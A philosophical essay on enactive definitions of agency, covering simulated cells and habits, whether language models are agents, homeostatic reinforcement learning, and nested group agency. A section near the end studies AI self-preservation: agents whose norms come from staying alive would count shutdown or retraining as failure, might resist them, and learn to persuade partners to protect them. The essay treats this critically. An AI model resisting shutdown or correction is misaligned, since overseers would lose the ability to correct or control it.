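Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be a source of activity, not just something that things happen to. This is hard to define exactly because physical interactions run both ways. One idea is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, as a cell does when it pumps ions through its membrane. But a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Another idea is to look for statistical signs that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. But diving off a cliff into the sea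 differs from falling off only for a split second at the top, after which gravity and the air determine how the person moves. A statistical measure would probably miss this difference without many nearly identical dives and falls to compare.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the terms of the interaction:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E) \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E) \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \subseteq Q$$

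$S$ is the state of the agent and $E$ is the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each state changes in a way that depends on both. $Q$ stands for all the conditions under which the two interact, and $p$ for the conditions that the agent can change. The third equation breaks the symmetry because the agent's state changes $p$ for some period $T$, and there is usually no matching equation for the environment.

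For the diver, $Q$ at first includes the solid ground. The diver pushes off, loses the ground's support, and then falls like anyone else. The push makes the dive an action. In the middle of a field the same push would produce a hop, so the effect of an action also depends on conditions in $Q$ that the agent doesn't control. Similarly, the wind carries the bird, but a slight movement of the bird's wings changes how it is carried. Agents don't have to make such changes all the time, and in the extreme case the only change they can make is to stop the interaction.

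One weakness of the equations, which Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge, is that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as part of the agent's state. If we include the angle of the bird's wings in $S$, for example, the third equation becomes part of the first. They reply that some conditions, such as where the diver stands in relation to the cliff edge, can't be moved into the state this way, but they would still like a more principled account.

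The last condition is normativity. Barandiaran and colleagues require that what an agent does can succeed or fail by a norm that comes from the agent itself. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremor, but the tremor isn't something they do, because it isn't aimed at anything and so can't succeed or fail. A planet can't fail to follow its orbit either. A coffee machine can fail, but only by the standards of the people who make or use it.

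### Five cases and a definition

*Defining Agency* applies the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis helps the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
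| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium climbing a sugar gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails every condition. Only the container gives it a shape, so it is not an individual, and without an individual there is nothing to act or to have norms. In passive osmosis, water crosses the membrane because of a difference in concentration. This may be good for the cell, but the cell does nothing to bring it about. The kitten needs warmth, but its mother provides it.

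These judgments apply to particular interactions, not to whole organisms. A kitten that crawls over to its mother is the source of that movement and meets all three conditions. A cell that pumps ions against a chemical gradient is regulating what crosses its membrane, so it passes the test that the cell undergoing osmosis failed.

The conditions describe what an agent is like but don't explain how anything comes to be like that. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define agency as a kind of organisation that would produce all three. A system is an agent in a particular interaction with its environment if and only if:

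1. It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation.
2. It needs certain conditions in order to continue. Its own organisation determines what they are, and the environment, which is everything outside the network that affects it and that it affects, determines whether they hold.
3. It changes the constraints on the interaction in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes.

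The network of mutual support makes the system an individual. The bacterium depends on the sugar, but the sugar isn't part of the bacterium because it doesn't depend on the bacterium in return. Norms arise because the network can fail, and asymmetry comes from the changes described in the third clause.

The processes in this definition can be chemical reactions in a cell, but they can also be organs in a body, patterns of brain activity or social habits. Being alive is enough for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its surroundings to survive, but an agent doesn't have to be alive. The definition excludes any system that only optimises a function fixed from outside, and the standard account treats every agent as such a system.

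A rock persists because nothing disturbs it, but a supercell thunderstorm lasts only as long as energy flows through it, and its parts help to keep it going. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, treats such storms as intermediate between simple physical patterns and organised systems like cells, and notes that they are short-lived and have little ability to adapt. A storm may therefore satisfy the first two clauses, at least roughly, but it fails the third because it doesn't steer itself towards the warm air that sustains it.

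### A simulated cell with something to lose

The definition says that norms arise from what a system needs to continue, but it doesn't explain how to measure them. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, do this for a very simple simulated cell. It has one kind of catalyst, A, which turns food, F, into more of itself and also decays. The amount of catalyst changes at the rate

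$$\frac{d[A]}{dt} = \frac{[F][A]^2}{2} - 0.45\,\frac{[A]^3}{6} - [A]$$

The first term is the production of new catalyst, the second is the same reaction running backwards, and the third is decay.

If the food level stays at 1.4, a cell with more than about 1.76 units of catalyst will settle at 7.57 units, and a cell with less will lose all its catalyst. If the food level stays below about 1.1, every cell will die. These limits follow from how the cell's reactions depend on its food. Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reaction rates but didn't set the limits separately.

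In the model, a viable cell will survive if nothing changes. A precarious cell will die unless its surroundings improve. For example, a cell with 1.5 units of catalyst is dying if the food level is 1.4, but it would recover if the level immediately rose to 1.6. A terminal cell is still alive, but food can't enter it fast enough to save it.

For each precarious state, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate a norm, which is the smallest steady increase in food that would make the cell viable again in time. Behaviour follows the norm if it changes the food level in the right direction, and it can do so more or less well. A norm in this sense is a fact about what would happen to the cell under other conditions, and doesn't itself move the cell.

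Barandiaran and Egbert then gave the cell an unreliable sensor for changes in the food level and let it swim and tumble like a bacterium. They describe three typical runs. One cell started slightly in the wrong direction, corrected itself too late and died. Another moved away from the food twice but recovered and survived. The third also survived. The model therefore allows for mistakes that aren't fatal, which autopoiesis alone did not. It also allows a cell to do the right thing and die anyway, because it is too slow or there isn't enough food.

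But the cell's swimming depends only on the food around it and not on its own condition, so it would swim the same way whether it was thriving or almost dead. This simple rule works in the model because more food is always better there. If the sensor responded to a chemical the cell couldn't use, though, the cell would pursue that chemical just as readily. Barandiaran and Egbert admit that a system can follow a norm "blindly" and ask whether such a system is really an agent. The same question applies to real bacteria if natural selection has tuned their sensors and swimming in advance.

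One answer is to make behaviour depend on metabolism. *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour* (Egbert, 2023) models simple cells that keep doing what they are doing as long as they are healthy. Such a cell can respond to a new food or poison without a sensor for either, because it responds to how the substance affects its own health.

It is less clear how close the connection has to be. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly independent of the rest of the organism. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the system as a whole must do the regulating, and that a controller with its own fixed norm would be an external constraint on the agent. The two views are compatible if the subsystem is only partly independent, but nobody has said how much independence is too much. A reflex can help an animal while working independently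 of the rest of its body, and *Defining Agency* leaves open whether the reflex is something the animal does.

### Whether norms must come from self-maintenance

David Hume observed that facts about how things are don't imply how they ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert reply, following Kant, that an organism's norms come from the conditions that make its existence possible. For example, a bacterium will soon cease to exist if it doesn't find food.

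This shows what the bacterium must do to continue, but not why continuing should count as success. A thunderstorm also needs certain conditions to continue, but it would be odd to say that it ought to find them. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (Farnsworth, 2018) lists a closed organisation and a built-in goal as separate requirements for autonomous agency, which suggests that the first doesn't guarantee the second. Barrett finds a related ambiguity in the enactive literature. In the original theory, self-production only rules out actions that would destroy the system. Andreas Weber and Varela argued in 2002 that autopoiesis has a purpose of its own, but according to Barrett they left it unclear whether this added anything to that prohibition. Barrett thinks that adaptivity clarified how self-production is linked to sense-making but didn't resolve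 the ambiguity.

Actions that endanger the agent are a more direct challenge to the definition, which requires an agent's actions to help maintain some of its own processes. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a hunger striker deliberately refuses food, yet neither is obviously malfunctioning.

Barandiaran and colleagues can account for the hunger striker because they allow norms to come from psychological and cultural forms of life as well as from the body, provided that these also sustain themselves. A hunger striker may be maintaining a commitment that organises their whole life, even while harming their health. The bee is a harder case because its sting does not seem to maintain anything in the bee. If the colony is the agent instead, the bee is not acting on a norm of its own.

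The main rival account easily explains the bee's behaviour. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that led natural selection to favour it. Bees have stings because stinging intruders helped the colonies of earlier bees, so a bee that stings and dies is doing what it should.

But this makes an organism's norms depend on its ancestry. If chemists built an exact copy of a natural cell from scratch, nothing in it would have a function on Millikan's account, and nothing could go wrong with it. Barandiaran and Egbert argue that Millikan has the order backwards, because selection favours a trait that already does something useful for the organism. This is plausible for the heart, which keeps its owner alive. It works less well for the sting, because selection favours traits that help an organism or its relatives reproduce, even if the organism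 dies. Self-maintenance therefore looks like one source of norms among others, unless enactivists can find a self-maintaining system behind every action that harms its agent.

### Habits that keep themselves going

Habits are the best-developed candidate for such a system. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare a habit to a trail across a field. People walk where the grass is thin, which keeps it thin. If they stop, the trail grows over.

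Their model is a simulated robot whose memory works like the grass. As the robot moves, it records its sensor and motor readings and how they are changing. When it gets similar readings later, the record pushes its motors to change as they did before, and also pulls them towards the recorded state. Each record has a weight $w$, which determines how strongly it affects the motors and changes at the rate

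$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -1 + 10\,d$$

Here $d$ is 1 when the robot's current state matches the record exactly, and it falls quickly toward 0 as the two diverge. If every sensor and motor reading ranges from 0 to 1, a record gains weight only while the robot's state is within about 0.05 of it. A record that the robot never revisits loses about 85% of its influence in 1,000 units of time.

In the simplest experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran made a robot move back and forth on one side of a light for 20 units of time and then let the memory control it. The robot continued the same movement, and when they moved it elsewhere it soon returned to the pattern. They also trained robots with two wheels and two light sensors for 100 units of time. Some learned to head straight for the light, some to approach it with a wiggle and some to avoid it. They moved the robot to a random place every 50 units of time,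 and the behaviour continued long after the original records would have faded without reinforcement. In a final experiment they skipped the training and started the robot with 5,000 random records. It still developed stable habits, which depended on its body and surroundings.

A habit of this kind arguably meets the enactive definition even though it has no metabolism. The records survive because the behaviour keeps returning to them, and the behaviour survives because of the records, so either would fade without the other. The light is part of the environment because it affects the habit but doesn't depend on it. When something disturbs the pattern, the pull towards familiar states tends to restore it, which helps to maintain the records.

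But if the habit is an agent, its only norm is to persist. The habit of approaching the light and the habit of avoiding it are equally successful if both persist. Egbert and Barandiaran call the trained habits "functional" because the robot does what it was trained to do, but that is the trainer's standard. The agent is also the habit rather than the robot, whose body is never at risk. And the habit is precarious only because the equation contains a −1 that makes the records fade, whereas a person's habits fade without anyone arranging it. Without that term, the robot could behave in much the same way with nothing at stake.

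Even so, the idea helps explain some self-destructive behaviour. Reaching for a cigarette maintains a smoker's habit while damaging their lungs, so the same act can succeed by one norm and fail by another. The idea doesn't help explain the honeybee's sting, because a honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal once and so can't form a habit of it.

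## Whether AI systems meet the enactive conditions

Under the enactive definition, a self-sustaining habit in a simulated robot comes closer to being an agent than the robot does. Language models can do far more than that robot, but ability isn't part of the definition. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the definition's three conditions to language models and concluded that the models don't sustain themselves as individuals, have no norms of their own and are only partly the source of their interaction with their surroundings.

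Barandiaran and Almendros accept that other theories of mind lead to a different conclusion. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a language model that reads a forecast of rain and recommends an umbrella has made the kind of inference that minds make, and it can count as an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros object that this is too liberal because not every output of a system is an action, just as being blown towards a bicycle by the wind, unlike reaching for it, is not an action.

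### Language models, one condition at a time

It is hard even to say which part of an AI system would be the individual, and none of the three candidates makes or maintains itself. The first is the text being processed, which the model converts into a large grid of numbers. The second is the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it transforms the grid. Training sets the parameters, and they stay fixed while the model runs, so a conversation leaves no trace in them. The third is the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes, and which people have to build and repair.

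The argument that AI systems lack norms of their own is based on how they are trained. The model receives the start of a sentence, such as "Elephants don't play", and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A program compares these probabilities with the word that came next, "chess", and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Later, people or other models rate whole answers, and further adjustments make highly rated answers more likely. Developers choose the measure of success at every stage, and a bad answer does the model no harm.

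Barandiaran and Almendros also see a sign of this in models' behaviour, because models can often find their mistakes when asked to look but otherwise don't notice them. This evidence is weaker now that developers train models to review their reasoning without being asked. The main argument doesn't depend on it, though, because a model that checks its work unprompted still applies a standard it got from training.

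Interactional asymmetry is the condition that AI systems come closest to meeting. A bare model takes in text, produces one token and keeps no memory of it. A program then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. They concede that feeding the output back in makes the model more of a source of its own behaviour, especially when developers add memory files, planning, self-review, tools or other agents. A model that writes a plan changes the conditions under which it produces all its later output. This resembles the equation in *Defining Agency* in which an agent's state alters the terms of an interaction. But the definition also requires such changes to help maintain the agent, and a plan for booking a flight doesn't help maintain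 the model.

Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "interlocutor automata" rather than agents. An automaton carries out complicated operations without supervision but doesn't set its own norms. An interlocutor automaton can also hold a conversation, and it mediates between its users and the written record it learned from, like a library that talks. Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the training text. Users supply part of the conversation too, much as people can imagine an absent friend's side of an exchange, except that a chatbot actually replies. Barandiaran and Almendros think it more accurate to call these models collective intelligence without agency than agency without intelligence, as the philosopher Luciano Floridi had described them.

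### Agents that keep running

Most of that analysis concerns chatbots, but some agents in 2026 keep notes between sessions. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, classified these and other systems by three requirements from the enactive theory of language: a body, two-way participation in language, and precariousness. Persistent personal agents met only the participation requirement. One of them, Hermes Agent, stores notes and a profile of its user and inserts them into later prompts. The notes change what it says, but nothing that happens to it reduces its ability to perceive or act.

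The notes do bring such an agent nearer to being an individual. The model writes them and they shape what it writes next, so they depend on each other as the robot's habit and its stored records do. But the robot's records fade if the habit stops, whereas the notes remain in a file, so someone could halt the agent for a year and restart it with nothing lost. Running for longer therefore makes an agent more clearly the source of its actions without giving it anything to lose. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing would come closer to having something to lose, since it would stop running if it earned too little, but its owner could still restart it from a copy.

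Chen and Chen list six research systems that meet all three of their requirements. In one, DECIDE-SIM, four language-model agents each have a supply of power that falls every turn. They can negotiate, threaten and transfer power to one another, and any agent that reaches zero shuts down permanently. Their requirements are less demanding than the enactive definition, because an agent can meet them by regulating a quantity, without producing any of its own parts. The language model running an agent is also unharmed when that agent shuts down. As with the robot's fading records, something is at stake only because a researcher wrote a rule.

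### Could any algorithm be an agent?

Johannes Jaeger, who approaches the question from biology, argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even if it controls a robot. If he is right, a better simulation wouldn't be an agent either. His argument relies on three differences between organisms and algorithms, and a functionalist can question each of them.

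Like the enactivists, Jaeger holds that a cell has the goal of staying alive because it produces itself. In Jaeger's view, an algorithm always acts on behalf of whoever supplied its instructions, data and objective. Even a language model trained on unlabelled text has the task of continuing text only because someone gave it that task.

Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production. John von Neumann showed that patterns can reproduce themselves in a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change by fixed rules, and in some later systems a program's operations can redefine its rules. Jaeger argues that current AI doesn't work this way, and that agency is "a matter of organization", not size. A functionalist can agree with both claims and conclude that a program with the right organisation would be an agent. It also shouldn't matter that a person wrote the program, since on the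 enactive account a system's norms depend on how it works now, not on who made it.

**Organisms have no separate software.** Jaeger doubts that even a self-producing program would be alive, because it would lack the right kind of body. A cell's DNA codes for the enzymes that read the DNA. Those enzymes work only after they fold, and the folding depends on the chemistry of the whole cell and isn't written in the DNA. Engineers, by contrast, design computers so that one machine can run many programs. A program can't make the machine it runs on, and it reaches the physical world only through sensors and motors that someone else has attached.

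The functionalist reply is to define a body by what it does. Chen and Chen count a simulated body as a body if its condition limits what the agent can perceive and do, and if the agent's actions have consequences for it. Designers can also make the separation less complete. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a network that classifies handwritten digits, which can in turn raise or lower its learning rate. This helped it adapt when the correct labels changed over time, and helped most when they changed fastest.

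Jaeger could answer that all of this is still simulation. But some simulations do the thing they simulate. A simulated calculator really does add, although a simulated storm produces no real rain. The disagreement is about whether simulated agency is real agency, and the biology of cells doesn't settle that.

**Organisms live in a large world.** Jaeger takes the term "large world" from Savage. An algorithm's world is small because it consists of code, formatted data and a computer, and every problem in it is well defined. An organism has to work with scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading information, and must decide what is relevant before it can solve anything. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can decide this in general, because it would need a list of facts to search for the relevant ones, and drawing up that list already requires deciding what is relevant.

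But a problem can be ill defined even when its format is well defined. A language-model agent receives a request as a string of tokens, which may leave the user's wishes as unclear as they would be to a person reading the same words. According to the big world hypothesis, artificial agents too are far smaller than their environment and have to keep learning. Jaeger wrote that "there are no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct", but Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree that language models aren't agents, report that the models can explain jokes and have passed tests of common sense designed to be hard for them. Jaeger also attributes a bacterium's ability to tell food from poison to mechanisms that evolved, and a functionalist will ask why training couldn't produce such mechanisms. The remaining difference is that food matters to the bacterium, while nothing matters to the program.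 This repeats the claim about self-production, so the argument from the large world adds little support of its own.

### Building in a need

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning is a better starting point for enactive AI than language modelling, because a reinforcement learner gathers its own data by acting and evaluates its behaviour by the results. A thermostat registers only the current gap between the temperature and its target, while a reinforcement learner can discover that a step with a low immediate reward was worth taking for what it led to. The paper contrasts such a learner with a system that has only watched traffic lights, which can predict that yellow follows green but has no other knowledge to use when a light breaks.

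Rafiee and Sutton find that reinforcement learning still falls short in three ways. The designer writes the reward, so the standard of success comes from outside the agent. In most systems, perception is a stage that precedes action, whereas enactivists regard perceiving as something an animal does, for example by turning its head to locate a sound. And designers usually treat the body as a detail of implementation. Rewarding an agent for its own learning progress only partly gives it internal standards. The paper proposes no system or test and ends with open questions, including whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned skills.

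Homeostatic reinforcement learning starts from something like the battery. *Homeostasis* is the regulation of an internal state, such as body temperature, within a range that supports life. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes making internal states of this kind an agent's primary source of reward. In the usual formula, the reward is

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

where $D$, the drive, measures how far the agent's internal state is from its ideal level, and $\beta$ is a constant. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used this formula for agents with an ideal energy level of 0. In one of their simulations the drive was the square of the energy level, $\beta$ was 100, each step used 0.003 units of energy and a meal added 0.1. An agent that eats when its energy is at −0.5 gets a reward of about 8.8, and one that eats at −0.1 gets about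 1. The simulated bacterium of the earlier model swam the same way whether it was thriving or dying, but these agents have more to gain from food when they are hungry.

Yoshida and Man tested whether such agents would help each other. They put two on a row of five squares, with food at the right-hand end and one agent, the partner, trapped at the left. The other agent could fetch food and either eat it or carry it to the partner. The run ended if either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1.

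An agent that cared only about its own energy didn't learn to share. Nor did one that could also see its partner's energy level. Sharing appeared when the researchers coupled the two agents by adding half of the partner's drive to the helper's own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

In a harder version, the helper couldn't see the partner's energy directly. Each agent had an outward expression, five numbers that depended on its energy in the same way for both agents. The helper could learn to infer energy from expression using its own energy and expression, and then apply what it learned to its partner. Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times, with and without that training.

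| What the helper had | Steps both survived, with training | Steps both survived, without training |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the partner only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Information and coupling | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The ranges cover two ways of presenting the information. A partner that started at 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the agents without coupling did hardly better than if they had never shared. The averages for coupled agents have margins of several hundred steps, but the gap between coupled and uncoupled agents after training is far too large to be chance. Yoshida and Man didn't expect coupling to help so much without training, and they call for more work to explain it.

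Chen and Chen built an agent with more at stake. It starts with 350 units of health, which can only fall. In each encounter, a simulated partner asks it a question, and it loses about 4 units to ageing unless the partner protects it. Appealing for protection uses 0.25 units, and answering the question as well brings the total to 1.75. Damage gets worse as health falls, but without that effect, an appeal alone would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 6% chance of success, and an answer with an appeal would need more than about 44%. The agent learns the chances of success from experience with different partners and styles of request, then picks the option that gives it the longest expected life.

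In the experiments, what the agent said depended on its health and its history, and it adapted to particular partners. When the experimenters reset its body, its words still influenced its partners but no longer affected how long it would live. That result follows almost directly from the design. Unlike a chatbot, the agent can lengthen or shorten its own future by what it says, but Chen and Chen wrote the rules of its body and told it to value a longer life. Its body also doesn't produce the program that chooses its words.

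### Whether vulnerability leads to care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that vulnerable agents will turn out to be trustworthy. Their paper proposes a framework with two conditions and reports no new experiments. The agent's sensors, motors and decision rule must be parts of the environment, so that events can damage or improve them. The agent must also tend to drift towards states from which it can't recover. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually doesn't meet the second condition, because when an agent's character dies in a game, the game restarts.

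Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such an agent will survive longest if it keeps many options available. They measure this with empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it later. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight different states has three bits of empowerment, and a dead agent has none. Other agents can expand or destroy its options, so over a long enough period it should benefit from keeping them capable too. An agent that is part of its world also has no fixed boundary, and may come to treat those it reliably coordinates with as extensions of itself.

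The evidence for the last step is thin. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its freedom so that a pet could move about. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but its objective was to keep its future actions and states varied, and the pet's state was among those it represented. They also cite the food-sharing experiments, where the researchers wrote the partner's need into the helper's drive. On the row of five squares, the uncoupled helper didn't learn to share even though the partner's starvation ended the run for both agents, so vulnerability and dependence on another were not enough in that case. This result isn't a direct test of the theory, since the helper was rewarded for keeping a comfortable energy level, not for living long or having many options.

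Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* supports a similar hope with a more general argument. What a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which depends on what kind of being it is. Beings of a similar kind should therefore have similar values, so designers should make AI as similar to humans as possible, including by giving it a precarious body. This idea is attractive because nobody can write down everything that matters. A machine told to solve climate change might get rid of humans, because nothing in the instruction rules that out. An AI that needed clean air and company would have some grasp of why the climate is worth saving, and wouldn't depend on its designers to foresee every bad solution.

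Similar needs don't guarantee peace, however. Two animals that need the same food compete because they value the same thing. Cannon admits that humans have built nuclear weapons despite being very alike, and claims only that shared conditions would help an AI see the right problem. An AI that became more like a person might also lose some of the advantages of a tireless machine.

The more serious worry is about control. If a system's norms come from what it needs to continue, shutdown is a failure by those norms, and so is any retraining that replaces the organisation that produces them, so resisting either would be a sign that the system was working properly. Barandiaran and Almendros note that an agent able to create its own norms could adopt other people's, but would also be "open to revolt". They suggest that language models' lack of this autonomy may be a safety feature. Even Chen and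 Chen's simple agent learns which appeals will persuade which partners to protect it.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They reply that a powerful system with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shared our priorities. They also expect mortal agents to be cautious, since agents that have learned some losses are permanent should avoid drastic gambles. But permanent shutdown is such a loss for the agent, and it reduces the agent's empowerment to zero. The same caution that might keep the agent from causing catastrophic harm would therefore give it a reason to resist shutdown.

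A passage that Cannon quotes from Stuart Russell offers a better defence: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, so leaving out self-maintenance doesn't remove the danger. But the danger is easier to deal with when the machine needs to stay on only to achieve some other goal, such as fetching coffee, than when staying on is its basic aim. Russell proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is unsure what they are. If someone reaches for the switch, the machine can take this as evidence that people prefer it to be off, and that switching off would therefore serve its aim. An agent whose basic aim is to continue would take the same gesture as evidence of a threat.

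An enactivist could answer that an agent may maintain something other than its body. An AI might sustain a commitment, as the hunger striker does. If that commitment were to people's welfare, the AI might accept shutdown for its sake. The enactive account allows this, but designers would have to make sure that this commitment, rather than another, was the self-sustaining one.

Yoshida and Man's results suggest that understanding a need and caring about it have different sources. Having needs like its partner's let the helper recognise when the partner was hungry, and helpers with both information and coupling kept the pair alive more than twice as long after this training. This partly supports Cannon's view that similar beings more easily see what matters to each other. But the helper had a reason to respond only because the researchers added the partner's drive to its own. In principle,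 they could have kept the partner's half of the formula and removed the helper's. The helper would then have been motivated to feed its partner, and to survive only as long as its survival was useful for that.

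## Nested agency: agents made of agents

In the food-sharing simulations, the helper's drive included half of its partner's hunger, but the two were still separate agents. A company, by contrast, is an example of nested agency because it seems to be an agent in addition to the people in it. It signs contracts, carries out plans and can outlast everyone who works there.

### Crowds, companies and ant colonies

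Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* is an edited conversation in which the language model Claude acts as interviewer. To decide whether a system is nested, Kulveit asks whether Dennett's intentional stance is useful for both the superagent and its subagents.

A crowd in a shopping mall is made of agents but doesn't qualify as one itself. Knowing where individual people are going and how bodies get through a narrow corridor helps predict how the crowd will move, but assuming the crowd has a goal of its own doesn't improve the prediction.

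A company qualifies as an agent made of agents. If a rival opens across the road from one of a supermarket chain's stores, we can expect the chain to cut prices at that store, without knowing which manager will make the decision. The managers are agents too, and some of what they do can be explained only by their own goals, such as getting promoted.

An ant colony is a less clear case of nested agency. It may be easier to predict if we treat it as trying to protect its queen and grow than if we follow each ant. But an ant mostly responds to chemical trails and nearby ants, so the design stance may be enough to predict what it does. In that case the colony would be an agent whose parts are not agents.

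The test depends on what the observer finds useful, and the answer can change. If the people in the mall begin a protest march, it may become worth asking what the crowd wants. Kulveit admits to having no satisfactory account of what turns a collection of agents into a real superagent. (An enactivist would ask whether the collective maintains itself.)

### What a theory of nested agents would need

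Kulveit wants a mathematical theory that would do for nested agents what game theory did for cooperation and conflict. Before game theory, people knew a good deal about these subjects, but their knowledge was scattered across books on war, gambling and board games, and few thought mathematics could help.

Such a theory would have to meet three requirements. Subagents and superagents must be the same type of mathematical object, so that a superagent can be part of something larger. The theory must be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where a superagent gains agency by reducing its members' agency. Its objects must also represent something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, such as a company's goal of making its employees more loyal.

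Voting theory fails the first requirement. The voters are agents, but the result of the vote is a decision or a contract, which has no beliefs or goals and can't vote in turn. In the conversation, Claude raises a similar objection to game theory. Players have preferences and strategies, but a coalition of players is usually a different type of object. The standard theory of coalitions, for example, describes each coalition only by the total payoff it can secure. Economists do treat whole firms as players, but then the model leaves out the employees.

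Cartesian frames do better on the first requirement, because both a team and its members are represented as frames. Kulveit finds them better suited to representing actions than beliefs or goals.

Kulveit is more interested in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory inputs. As he tells the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea, and isn't, can correct the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup. Evolution has fixed some predictions, such as the one for body temperature, so people can only make them come true by acting. Goals are then a kind of belief, and a theory of nested agents would need only one type of object for both. Some theorists extend the idea to larger systems by drawing one statistical boundary inside another.

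Kulveit compares the current state of active inference to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still unsure which formulations were equivalent. It is also unclear whether the theory applies to a group when it applies to each member. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) simulated games between active inference agents. Each agent tries to minimise a quantity called expected free energy, which is lower when the agent expects outcomes it prefers and expects to be less uncertain. The group as a whole did not necessarily minimise it, so a group of active inference agents need not behave like one large active inference agent.

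### The discursive dilemma

Majority voting can give a group contradictory beliefs as well as a circular ranking of options. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a court of three judges that has to decide whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q).

| | Was there a valid contract? (p) | Did the defendant break it? (q) | Is the defendant liable? (p and q) |
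|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is perfectly consistent. But the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q".

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and in 2002 they proved that it extends beyond majority voting. If a procedure accepts every consistent combination of views, counts all members equally, and settles each proposition by the same rule, based only on what members think of that proposition, then the group's judgements will be incomplete or inconsistent for some combinations of views.

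The court can avoid this by voting on only some of the propositions. If the judges vote only on p and q and then apply the law, the court finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. If they vote only on liability, the defendant wins, but the majority has no consistent set of reasons to give.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group needs a way to keep its judgements consistent if it is to act as an agent over time, because today's decision has to fit with earlier ones. The group's judgements depend entirely on its members and how they are organised, but its view on a question need not match what most members think. When a court votes on p and q, asking each judge whether the defendant is liable gives the wrong prediction of the verdict. The correct prediction comes from treating the court itself as believing p and q and drawing the obvious conclusion.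 The intentional stance is therefore useful for the court as well as for the judges.

The judges can also exploit the procedure. The second judge, who believes the defendant isn't liable, can bring about that verdict by voting against p as well as q. The majority then rejects p, and the court finds for the defendant. A theory of nested agents therefore has to cover what members do to influence the group as well as how the group combines their views.

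### How large a goal an agent can pursue

In 2019 the biologist Michael Levin proposed an account of nested agency that applies both to judges, who can discuss their views and vote on them, and to the cells of a body, which can't. In this account, the size of a self is the size of the goals it can pursue, measured by the distance in space and time over which it can register events and try to influence them. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it now and a few moments ago. A dog can care about what happens in its neighbourhood today, but not about what will happen in another town next month. People can work towards things that will happen on other continents after they die.

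On this account, cells form a larger self when they share enough information to pursue a goal that none of them could pursue alone. Many cells in a body connect to their neighbours through small channels that carry electrical signals and molecules. If a salamander loses a leg, its cells build a new one and stop when it is complete, although no single cell has any use for a leg of the right length or can measure one.

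Levin's test case is cancer. A cell that stops exchanging signals with its neighbours goes back to the goals of a single-celled organism, which are to feed, divide and move to wherever conditions are good. The rest of the body becomes part of its environment, so in Levin's view the cancer cell has a smaller self than a healthy cell but is no more selfish.

If this is right, restoring the cell's electrical state might bring it back under control even if its genes are still damaged. Levin and Brook Chernet tested this in tadpoles. They gave frog embryos human genes that cause tumours, and altered some cells to keep their voltage closer to that of healthy cells. Fewer tumours formed, although the tumour-causing genes were still active.

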